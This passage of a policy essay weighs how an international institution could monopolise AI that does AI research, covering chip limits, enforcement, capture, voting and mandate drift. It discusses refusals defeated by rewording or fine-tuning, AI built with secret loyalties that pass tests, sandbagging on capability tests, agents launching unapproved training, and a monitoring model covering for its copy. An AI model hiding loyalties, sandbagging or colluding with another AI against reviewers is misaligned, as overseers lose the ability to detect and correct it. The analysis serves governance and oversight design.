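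Forethought's rule would preserve more of AI's benefits, while Scher and colleagues' rule would be easier to check. Both rules mainly govern training, so neither would confine existing AI that can do AI research.

### Why a limit on training does not confine running

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The number of AI agents that a group can run at once depends on how quickly its chips produce tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write:

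agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose, for illustration, that someone has 16 chips, each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, and each agent needs 50 tokens per second. The chips can then run 16 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 320 agents.

Measured speeds give results well above and well below that figure. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), engineers ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 96 H100s and produced 22,300 output tokens per second for every eight chips, or about 2,790 per chip. A year later, DeepSeek's much larger V4 Pro produced 255 tokens per second on each of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with every user receiving 75 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*. A B200 performs a little over twice as many operations per second as an H100, so Scher and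 colleagues' limit would allow about seven B200s.

| Inputs | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per agent | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 16 | 1,000 | 50 | 320 |
| DeepSeek on H100s, measured by LMSYS | 16 | 2,790 | 50 | about 890 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200s, measured by SemiAnalysis | 7 | 255 | 75 | about 24 |

The 890 figure is probably too high for a real group with 16 chips. LMSYS used a large cluster in which some chips read the input while others wrote the output, and in a small cluster the same chips would have to do both. The 24 figure is more relevant to research because it comes from a stronger model. It could rise if the group accepted slower agents, since a chip that serves many agents at once produces more tokens in total. It could also fall, because research agents often read long files and logs.

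Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights, which take up roughly 800 of their 1,280 gigabytes when stored at four bits each.

Even 24 agents working day and night would put in as many hours as 72 people working eight-hour shifts. They would achieve much less than 72 good researchers, because agents still need people to step in. Their experiments would also need chips, which then couldn't be used to run agents. A small hidden group could therefore look for better algorithms on small models, but it couldn't test its ideas on large ones.

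A bigger group could spread its agents over many small sites. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data over very fast links, but separate agents can work on separate tasks and share results over an ordinary internet connection. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if their owners have networked them to work together, but it would still be difficult to prove that twenty rented offices belong to one project.

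The limit would also allow more agents as chips improve. In *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), LMSYS got 13,386 output tokens per second from each GB200 chip, 4.8 times as many as from an H100. A limit measured in operations per second would count a GB200 as only about two and a half H100s, so it would allow almost twice as many agents on GB200s as on H100s. Regulators would need to revise the limit whenever a new generation of chips appeared.

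Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how AI is run as well as how it is trained, which would take more invasive measures. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. The 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI make that judgement hard to maintain.

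One proposed method for checking compliance is to have inspectors fit slow cables between a data centre's chips. Training models needs much faster connections than running them does, so the data centre could still run models but could hardly train them. This would help enforce a ban on training, but it wouldn't stop the data centre from running large numbers of research agents.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 operations, and regulate those above 10^21. The rule is simple but a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that DeepSeek used a fifth of that to train V3.2, released in 2025. Yet V3.2 scored 146 on the Epoch Capabilities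 Index, which combines many tests into one score, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Miotti accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure and would have states review the thresholds every year.

A law that restricts who may run a model should therefore depend mainly on tests of what the model can do. Regulators could use training compute to decide which models to test first. States would still have to agree on the tests, and developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on them.

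### Does a ban on AI improving AI add anything?

Critics of ControlAI's ban on using AI to improve AI say that it adds little to the rest of the plan. ControlAI answers that the ban covers only "found systems" and so leaves most ordinary software alone, but this addresses how much software the ban would restrict, not whether the plan needs it. When ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* on the forum LessWrong, a reader criticising a different part of the plan made a point that answers the critics better, arguing that monitoring large data centres cannot easily stop progress in algorithms. If so, the ban would cover research that limits on chips miss, such as a few hundred agents searching for better training methods on a small cluster.

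How much the rule adds depends on who might break it. A secret group that already ignores the limits on training would probably ignore this rule too. A large company couldn't ignore it, because thousands of its employees would know it was breaking the law and some would report it. Large companies now do most of the research that worries supporters of confinement, so the rule could make a substantial difference even if enforcement were imperfect.

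### How soon anyone could download such a system

Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have released them, so a monopoly would have to begin before strong research-capable AI became available as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

There is little time to decide what to restrict before open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months in October 2025, so the gap has not closed.

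Open models may be further behind in research ability than this average suggests. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by six to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are. But Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as closed ones.

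A reasonable working assumption is that open-weight models lag the leading models by four to eight months. In August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. If the lag holds for research too, open-weight models would reach a similar level between December 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic's figure also reflects the tools its staff have built around Claude and how far they trust it. Open-weight developers could also decide to stop releasing their best models.

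Even so, a treaty is unlikely to be in place in time. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days after the agreement took effect to find, list and move their chips, and that step alone would take as long as the average lag.

Limits on chips would also become less effective at restricting each generation of models over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year or less earlier. A gaming computer may therefore be able to run a model next year that is as capable as one that needs a $500,000 cluster today.

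Confinement would probably have to start above the ability of the open models available when it came into force. States could still reserve the next generations for the institution, but they would have to assume that anyone could use the current one. If they set the boundary any lower, honest companies would obey the law, but anyone else could evade it by downloading an open model.

### What to do about systems already on sale

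Companies already sell AI systems that can do research tasks, and a new law would have to specify what happens to them. Governments could order companies to withdraw these systems or remove their research functions, or could exempt them.

Withdrawing a closed model is technically easy because the developer controls the computers that run it. Miotti proposes that states prepare to cut off access in an emergency and rehearse this regularly. A permanent ban would be extremely disruptive. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and banning them all would remove most of the AI services that people rely on. The ban also would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and many customers would switch to those.

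A developer could instead block only AI research, by training its model to refuse such work or by monitoring what customers ask for. Customers would keep most of the product, but the developer would have to tell AI research apart from the ordinary programming it resembles. A hospital training a program to read scans may ask for much the same help as a laboratory training a language model, and a filter strict enough to stop the laboratory would then block the hospital too.

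Refusals are also easy to defeat. Scher and colleagues note that carefully worded requests can still get today's leading models to produce what their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Monitoring is more promising for closed models, because a developer can look at the whole pattern of a customer's use. Many companies already look for customers who want help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how thorough those checks are.

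A bigger gap is that the developer could sell the restricted version and keep the unrestricted one for its own research staff, who use it far more intensively than most customers. Inspectors would have to check what a company runs internally as well as what it sells.

Exempting existing models would cause the least disruption. Under the exemption that Scher and colleagues choose, people could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. They reason that nobody can stop the use of open weights, but states can prevent large modifications. However, existing models could go on doing AI research everywhere. An exemption based on a date would also encourage developers to finish and release their strongest models just before the deadline. A rush of releases during the negotiations would be an early sign of this.

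A mixed approach seems best, in which ordinary customers could keep the systems they have but AI developers could no longer use them for large-scale AI research outside the institution. Regulators would withdraw a closed model only if tests showed that it exceeded an agreed level of research ability. This would put most of the burden on a few companies that inspectors can watch and leave small users largely alone. The companies would oppose this because their research staff now depend on these tools.

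### Finding those who break the rules

Chip registers are the usual starting point. Hausenloy and colleagues want a "chip directory" and controls on exports to countries that stay outside the treaty. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, each state would list its large clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips and could not destroy any without supervision. New chips are fairly easy to track because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only two or three companies dominate the market for specialised memory.

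Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Missing small clusters may be acceptable for a limit on training, since they train slowly, but 100 chips can run a large team of agents. Registers also depend on honest governments, because a state that wanted a secret project could leave its own chips off the list. China is also building a supply chain that foreign inspectors may find harder to follow.

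A register shows where chips are, but not what people do with them. To track their use, Scher and colleagues propose putting inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic in the monitored data centres. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

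These methods can reveal a large training run, but they are less useful for distinguishing between uses of a trained model. A thousand agents that improve a training algorithm may draw about as much power as a thousand that answer customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read samples of the work, which would expose private conversations and trade secrets. Armies and intelligence agencies would resist this most strongly. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, but those are also where a government could most easily hide a project.

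Controls built into the chips could eventually reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls good enough to withstand a capable state acting in secret would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready within months. They think someone has to be on site until then.

Hausenloy and colleagues would rely partly on cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs. This covers developers who rent their chips but misses those who own their data centres. One reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that a cloud company would be slow to use a shutdown switch if doing so cost it money. They suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

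Short-notice inspections could deal with suspicious sites that nobody had declared. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement explains that any member state could request one, but the governing council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would also rely on their own intelligence services. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the council 15 members and let a majority approve inspections. That version would work better against the great powers, but they would be less likely to sign it.

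The speed of inspections is another problem. The agreement would let states require that inspectors be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. That is fast enough to catch a training run that lasts months. But a group running a copied model can stop its agents and delete the weights in minutes, and keep another copy elsewhere. Inspectors would often find idle chips, so they would need records of how the chips had been used that the operator could not alter.

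Whistleblowers can reveal what sensors miss, because they know what a project is for. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models, few enough for governments to interview many of them. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would protect people who report violations and let them report confidentially. Forethought also relies on whistleblowers, along with penalties that could include prison or losing the right to train models.

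Whistleblowing becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of the work. A secret project that once needed 200 researchers might need ten people and several hundred AI agents, leaving far fewer people who could report it. Those ten might all be loyal, or might live in a country where reporting the government is dangerous. Regulators could respond by paying large rewards and by seeking reports from the people who install chips, supply electricity and rent out buildings, as well as from researchers.

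Detecting violations only helps if states act on them. Under the agreement, a state accused of a violation would have five days to answer an inquiry. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, and as a last resort states could use targeted cyberattacks or military force. These threats might deter a government from building a large data centre, but they are poorly suited to small clusters, because a state would be very unlikely to bomb an office building on the suspicion that someone inside was running a downloaded model. In cases like that, the institution's monopoly would depend on each government's willingness to enforce it through ordinary police work.

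## Deciding who controls the institution and preventing its capture

If enforcement works, the institution will be the only place where anyone can lawfully run the strongest AI that can do AI research. Forethought expects such AI to be the main reason a small lead could turn into a decisive advantage over rivals, so many people would want to control the institution. Its founders therefore have to plan for capture, in which a state, a company or the institution's own staff use it for purposes outside its mandate.

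The state that hosts the institution's computers, or its strongest member, could take it over. Companies that supply its models and staff could come to run it through their expertise. Its own leaders could use its AI for themselves. Giving the institution a monopoly also removes its rivals, and with them many of the people able to notice a takeover and resist it.

### The strongest state: lessons from 1946

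In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Acheson relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The State Department published their plan in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

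*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep the safer work, including most research and low-risk reactors, under licence. The report doubted that inspectors could stop rival nations from cheating, and used mining to show why ownership is easier to enforce. If any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to establish what each mine's ore was for, but if only the Authority could mine it, any other uranium mine would be a violation regardless of its purpose.

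This argument is weaker for AI because inspectors would still have to find out whether people were using a model for AI research or ordinary software development.

Because the Authority's plants would have to stand on some country's soil, the consultants wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country could gain much by seizing the ones on its territory. A seizure would also warn everyone else. Spreading out data centres in the same way would protect the chips, but it would do less to protect the models, because a country that seized a single data centre might get a complete copy of the weights.

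President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto, and it wanted states to ban and destroy atomic bombs before they agreed on controls. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

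Both sides had reasonable arguments about the veto. A country that can veto its own punishment has little to fear from breaking the rules. But most UN members sided with the United States at the time, so giving up the veto would have put the Soviet atomic industry under the control of a majority that the Soviet government expected to vote against it. China would face much the same choice if it joined a laboratory run by the United States and its allies.

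The order of steps caused as much trouble as the voting. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the charter was expected to set the order in which the Authority took up its tasks, because each step would change what each country held. An AI treaty needs a similar schedule. If other countries had to register their chips and stop their research before American companies moved their models into the institution, the United States would have a monopoly in the meantime, and the others would have only its promise to give that monopoly up.

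Britain's experience in the same year shows that such a promise may not hold. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. The two countries did not resume close collaboration until 1958.

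Congress, which had not signed the agreement, changed the law, and Britain had no way to object. This did not require any American official to plot against Britain. Britain recovered little nuclear cooperation before 1958, and it did so largely because the Americans needed its share of uranium from the Belgian Congo. In 1948 they gave Britain some information in exchange for ore. Members of an AI institution would be safer if they too held something the strongest state could not do without. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, for instance, and South Korea makes much of the world's specialised memory.

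A strong state could also gradually take control of the institution through its role in security. Brundage proposes that governments be closely involved in protecting a joint project, and suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly test its defences by attacking them. He worries that this could create the impression, or the reality, of "capture by the national security state", but sees no better way to make the project secure. The danger is greatest where security officers decide who may enter a building or read a file, because they can gradually exclude foreign staff by denying them clearance. A joint security service with officers from several members would be slower and have more people to vet, but no single government could use it to exclude the others.

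### The companies that supply models and staff

The institution would at first depend on the companies whose work it was taking over, because they trained the models, know their faults, and employ most of the people who can run them. Regulators have a milder form of this problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise. In AI that means mostly the dominant companies, and these companies have their own interests.

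The best evidence on how companies use that position comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States and counted how many mentioned each channel:

| Channel | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding the researchers who advise governments | 10 |
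| Managing what information outsiders receive | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are the impressions of 17 people and don't measure how often companies succeed. The experts also mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas a sanctioned institution would run AI itself as well as make rules for others. Still, companies could use the same channels to influence the institution. Engineers on loan from a company could propose experiments that solve their employer's problems, and the company could choose which of its model's failures to disclose.

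Other industries may also try to influence the institution. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that schools, hospitals, lawyers, media companies and many white-collar professions stand to lose from AI, and that any of them might lobby a central regulator. Technology companies, by contrast, have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Capture could therefore also extend the institution's monopoly to too many models, because a profession that feared automation would have good reason to argue that a harmless model should be confined to the institution.

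The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first global satellite network in the 1960s, handed its management to a private company and later took it back. The US government had created the company, COMSAT, to develop the network, and COMSAT managed Intelsat's system for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). COMSAT had to contract out the satellites through competitive bidding. The other members accepted an American manager partly because the founding agreements were temporary and required the United States to call new negotiations. Those negotiations ended COMSAT's role after a transition that lasted until 1979.

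An AI institution could borrow both ideas by limiting any management contract to a few years and using models from at least two suppliers. It should also own its copies of the weights and the training records, so that a company cannot threaten to withdraw them. Barring staff from joining a supplier for, say, two years after they leave would also help, but it would put off some of the best researchers, who could earn far more elsewhere. High pay would reduce this problem but not remove it. A founder who must choose between the strict rule and hiring these researchers should probably apply the rule only to the people who judge whether models are safe.

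### The institution's own leaders

People who seize power have always needed helpers. Soldiers have to follow the orders and officials have to keep the offices running, and enough of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, so that a very small group, or one person, could take over even an established democracy. They describe three ways:

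- Heads of governments or armies could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Leaders of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. The AI would pass its tests and serve its customers, and much later act for the person who had arranged it.
- A few insiders could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

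An institution confined to alignment research could still be captured, even though it would sell nothing and command no army. Its staff would study how to make an AI reliably pursue what somebody intends, and a director who wanted a loyal AI would need that knowledge. They would also be the world's experts on how hidden aims escape detection. Because the institution's AI would help train later models, it could pass a secret loyalty on to them without anyone having to insert it again.

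The argument rests on reasoning about future systems, and there is no case of such a coup to examine. A coup of this kind would require AI considerably stronger than the agents of 2026, which still often need a person to step in. The rules have to be in place before a director has such an AI, though, because by then the director will be in a good position to refuse them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse, and share their strongest systems with several parties. In a designated institution, the auditors would have to answer to the member states, not the director. They would also need access to the training data and intermediate versions of a model, because a secret loyalty would be designed to escape detection in tests of the finished model. No one, including the director, should be able to give the AI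 unrecorded instructions.

Brundage distinguishes between the people who may know how a model behaves and those who may change its behaviour. He wants everyone inside the institution to know who is in each group, so that if leaders lie about this, staff will quickly expose the lie and the members can replace the leaders. This requires enough staff to notice a lie and report it, so members may want to keep people in some jobs even when the AI could do them more cheaply.

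### What rivals contribute, and what they cost

Rivals make things harder for a careful developer, but they also watch it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and tentatively opposes the single one because it would concentrate too much power. With one project, few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, so its leaders could more easily make its AI secretly loyal to them. Without competitors, the project would not have to sell good AI to the public, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. The project would also grow closer to the US government, because the president could give one project far more attention than he could give each of five.

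Forethought considered building checks into such a project, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but found no plan that was nearly strong enough. A company with competitors has to sell its best products to survive, whereas a monopoly shares them only because a policy requires it to, and a powerful monopoly could drop the policy.

Much of this also applies to a confined institution, but oversight would be harder. Forethought's preferred remedies rely on giving other people access to nearly the best AI, which confinement forbids, so the institution would need other overseers. Members could pay for a second, smaller body with its own staff and director and full access to the same models. Its only job would be to look for faults and hidden loyalties in the first body's work.

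Forethought argues against a single project but stresses that the case is far from settled. Competing companies may neglect safety to stay ahead. Forethought thinks regulation could fix much of this, and that companies also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and criticising each other's models. But it admits that it is hard to regulate such a young field well. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people who favour confinement do. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% has much more reason to accept the danger of a monopoly, and Forethought names this as one way its conclusion could be wrong.

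A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more favourable to a project owned by several democracies. It compares that project with a purely American one and with private companies, and tentatively ranks it first among the feasible options. Another version of the note, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty. In a footnote to that version, the author says he has growing doubts. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

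Whether the world should have one laboratory or several depends on which failure it fears more. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 5% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If a single escaped AI would be a catastrophe, five laboratories are much worse than one. But if the failure is a takeover by a faction, what matters is whether anyone is left to resist, and the chance that all five fall is 0.05^5, or about one in three million. Real laboratories would share staff, methods and perhaps the same flawed models, so the true chance would be far higher, though still lower than the chance of a single laboratory falling.

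In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, proposes a network of publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories in different countries rather than a single institution. They would work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI. If a government turned authoritarian and seized its laboratory, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others could respond. But each additional laboratory makes confinement less effective, because it is another place where people could lose control of an AI or steal its weights.

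A small network, perhaps three laboratories in different countries under a common treaty, looks like a reasonable compromise for alignment research. The laboratories could repeat each other's experiments, as good science requires, and three are still few enough to guard. But the network only helps prevent capture if each laboratory has its own director, staff, chips and copy of the models.

### Sharing out the votes

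Early international organisations mostly required unanimity, because governments thought that outvoting a state violated its sovereignty. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, majority voting began in the technical bodies of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Unanimity was impractical for them, and states were willing to give up their vetoes because the bodies had narrow powers. This favours a narrow mandate for the AI institution, since a government may accept being outvoted on which lie detector to test next but not on whether to build a superintelligence.

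Intelsat gave members votes according to their use of the system, initially estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5% however many countries joined, so nothing could pass without its support. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. According to Forethought, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement on budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

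The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. A superpower with a large technological lead had agreed to give up control and followed through. That is encouraging, but the United States had wanted the network partly to win friends in the Cold War, and it had less to lose than it would with AI.

Forethought bases its AI proposal on these rules. The founders would be nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other members, including companies, which would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as releasing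 weights or setting the AI's goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

Requiring a minimum number of founders protects the smaller members more than the vote shares do. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. It would still need five other founders, one more than its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But the draft treaty in Forethought's longer version mentions only the two-thirds of votes, so negotiators who copied it could remove the main check on the United States without noticing.

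The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. Forethought's list includes the choice of company to develop the AI, limits on what the AI may be loyal to, and changes to the treaty. It doesn't include how the staff use the AI from day to day or how they divide its computing power between projects. In an institution that exists to do alignment research, those choices determine whether it does any, and the strongest member could make them alone.

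If an institution's n members have equal votes and an action needs approval from k of them, a faction must control k members to force the action through. To block it, a faction needs n − k + 1 members, which leaves fewer than k to approve it. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so each extra member needed for capture reduces the number needed to block by one.

The table applies this to five members. The percentages are based on the assumption that members decide independently, each with a 20% chance of joining a faction that wants to force through a bad action or, in a separate case, a 20% chance of joining one that wants to block a good action.

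| Approvals needed, out of 5 | Members needed to capture | Members needed to block | Chance of capture | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring four approvals instead of three makes capture about nine times less likely, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that the institution will be unable to do something it should. Requiring unanimity would leave it unable to act most of the time. If two members always vote with their powerful ally, the table understates the risk of capture. That ally would then control the institution under a rule of three and would have to win over one more country under a rule of four.

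The voting threshold can vary with the decision. Four of five is sensible for actions that members couldn't undo, such as releasing weights, training a stronger model or changing what the AI is loyal to, because members could still approve a wrongly blocked release the next year. Three of five would be enough for budgets and research plans.

Stopping the work should take fewer votes than starting it. If any two of five members could order a halt, a faction would have to control four to prevent one. But a member state with a secret project of its own would want to halt the institution's work, and would need only one other member's vote. Halts could lapse after, say, 30 days unless three members voted to extend them. The rules could also require the members who called for a halt to state their reasons and open their own data centres to inspectors.

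### Keys, switches and end dates

A host government could ignore a vote, so Forethought also wants physical safeguards. It would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders.

The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979. Suppose any two of five members should be able to recover a secret number, the key that unlocks the weights. Someone draws a sloping straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each member a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, since lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Two members can draw the line and read off the number. Requiring three members takes a parabola instead of a line, and requiring k members takes a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that keeps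 members from guessing the key from the size of their numbers.

Shared keys protect a stored model much better than a running one. To run the model, the members have to combine their parts of the key, and the chips then hold usable weights. An alignment laboratory would run its models every day, so soldiers who entered the building while a model was running might find its weights decrypted. Some chips have protected areas that are harder to steal from, but Brundage notes that a full-sized model didn't fit into them when he wrote. Until better chips exist, the founders should treat shared keys as protection for backups and for models set aside as too dangerous to use.

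Forethought proposes kill switches on the data centres that run the models. Half of these data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to the switches, mainly to stop the United States from taking full control once the AI was strong enough. Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse. Its fallback is for each founding country to own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. That would limit the harm any one government could do in a panic, but also how much it could do against a usurper. Neither kind of switch would disable copies of the weights that somebody had already taken out of the data centres.

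Each member government would also have to test the switch that turns off its share of the chips. Otherwise, it couldn't know whether the host had quietly disconnected the switch. A yearly drill would interrupt research for a few hours.

End dates address capture that nobody notices in time. Forethought's draft treaty would be interim, and members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members took nine years to replace their interim rules. Nearly two decades is a long time to leave one country in charge, and the promise to renegotiate would be least reliable once that country had AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a possible future in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government without anyone planning it. A state that controlled such a project could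 refuse to negotiate.

Shorter terms would help, with a review every two or three years while the institution's AI is still too weak to make its owner unbeatable. The treaty could let the institution's permission to do AI research expire while the ban on everyone else continued. A captured institution would then lose its right to operate unless the members voted to renew it. If the ban expired too, a failure to agree would let every company resume AI research at once, and a state that wanted to race could bring this about by stalling. The drawback of letting the permission expire is that a quarrel among members over something unrelated could stop useful safety research.

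### Early signs of capture

Most forms of capture would be visible before they were complete, provided that people outside the institution could see how it divides its computing power, whom it employs and how members vote. The treaty should make it publish these. Members should worry if they see any of the following:

- The host country's security service starts to decide which foreign staff may enter a building or see a result that they could see before.
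- A national legislature considers a law that would restrict what the institution may share with its own members, as Congress did in 1946.
- Computing time goes to projects that other members may not review, or to work that only one government or company asked for.
- The institution drops its second supplier of models, or the people who approved a company's model go to work for that company.
- A small group gets a new model weeks before the auditors do, or the director's office has an exemption from keeping records of what it asks the AI.
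- Leaders take more and more decisions under emergency rules that need fewer votes.
- Somebody postpones the drill of the off switches, or the talks on renewing the treaty, and offers no new date.
- Staff stop reporting problems altogether. In a laboratory of any size, a year without a single complaint more likely means that people are afraid to complain than that nothing has gone wrong.

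## Keeping the institution's AI on alignment research

Even if no state, company or director captures the institution, its work could move away from alignment. Researchers might ask for a slightly stronger model to study, then for a cheaper way to train it, and reviewers might find each request reasonable. After some years, the institution would be doing capabilities research and still calling it alignment. This mandate drift can happen without bad faith, so voting rules and shared keys do little to prevent it. The institution also needs rules about which experiments its staff and AI may run.

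### From an idea to an experiment

The member states would start by listing, in writing, the kinds of project they permit and the kinds they forbid. "Alignment research" is too broad for an entry on the permitted list, because people can describe almost any work on AI that way. A usable entry would name a question, the strongest model that researchers may use on it, and the result that would settle it. MIRI's draft agreement makes a similar division, but applies it to research everywhere. The treaty's technical staff would monitor and review "controlled" research, and no member state could conduct or assist "prohibited" research.

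Researchers would need approval before they got any computing time. A review after training would have less force, because the team could argue that deleting the model would waste the work. The program that assigns jobs to chips could refuse any job without a project number and stop any project that had used up its budget. This check matters more with research-capable AI, because agents launch many experiments themselves. An agent told to improve a lie detector might decide that a better language model would help and try to train one.

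Every job would leave a record of its code, data, starting model and results, and the instructions people gave the agents. Neither the team nor its agents should be able to edit these records. Under MIRI's agreement, the technical staff could ask for data at set points in a large training run and pause the run if they found something alarming. The institution's own overseers should have at least that much power.

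Outside reviewers would compare what each team proposed with what it ran on its chips. They should check some projects at random and without notice, since a team that expected a check might first hide any work it hadn't proposed.

Approval would lapse after a fixed time, perhaps a year. To renew it, a team would have to report what it had learned and show that it still needed the same models. MIRI's agreement provides for a review conference every three years, which may be often enough for the list of permitted projects but is far too infrequent for individual projects.

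The volume of work is the main practical difficulty. The committee overseeing research on the smallpox virus assessed ten projects in 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). A laboratory full of AI agents might run thousands of experiments a week. No committee could read them all, so reviewers would have to approve a budget and a class of experiments, then use AI to search the records for anything they hadn't approved. If that AI were a copy of the one doing the research, it might make the same mistakes or even cover for it. Reviewers would need to use a different model and still read a sample of the records themselves.

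### Why the line is hard to hold

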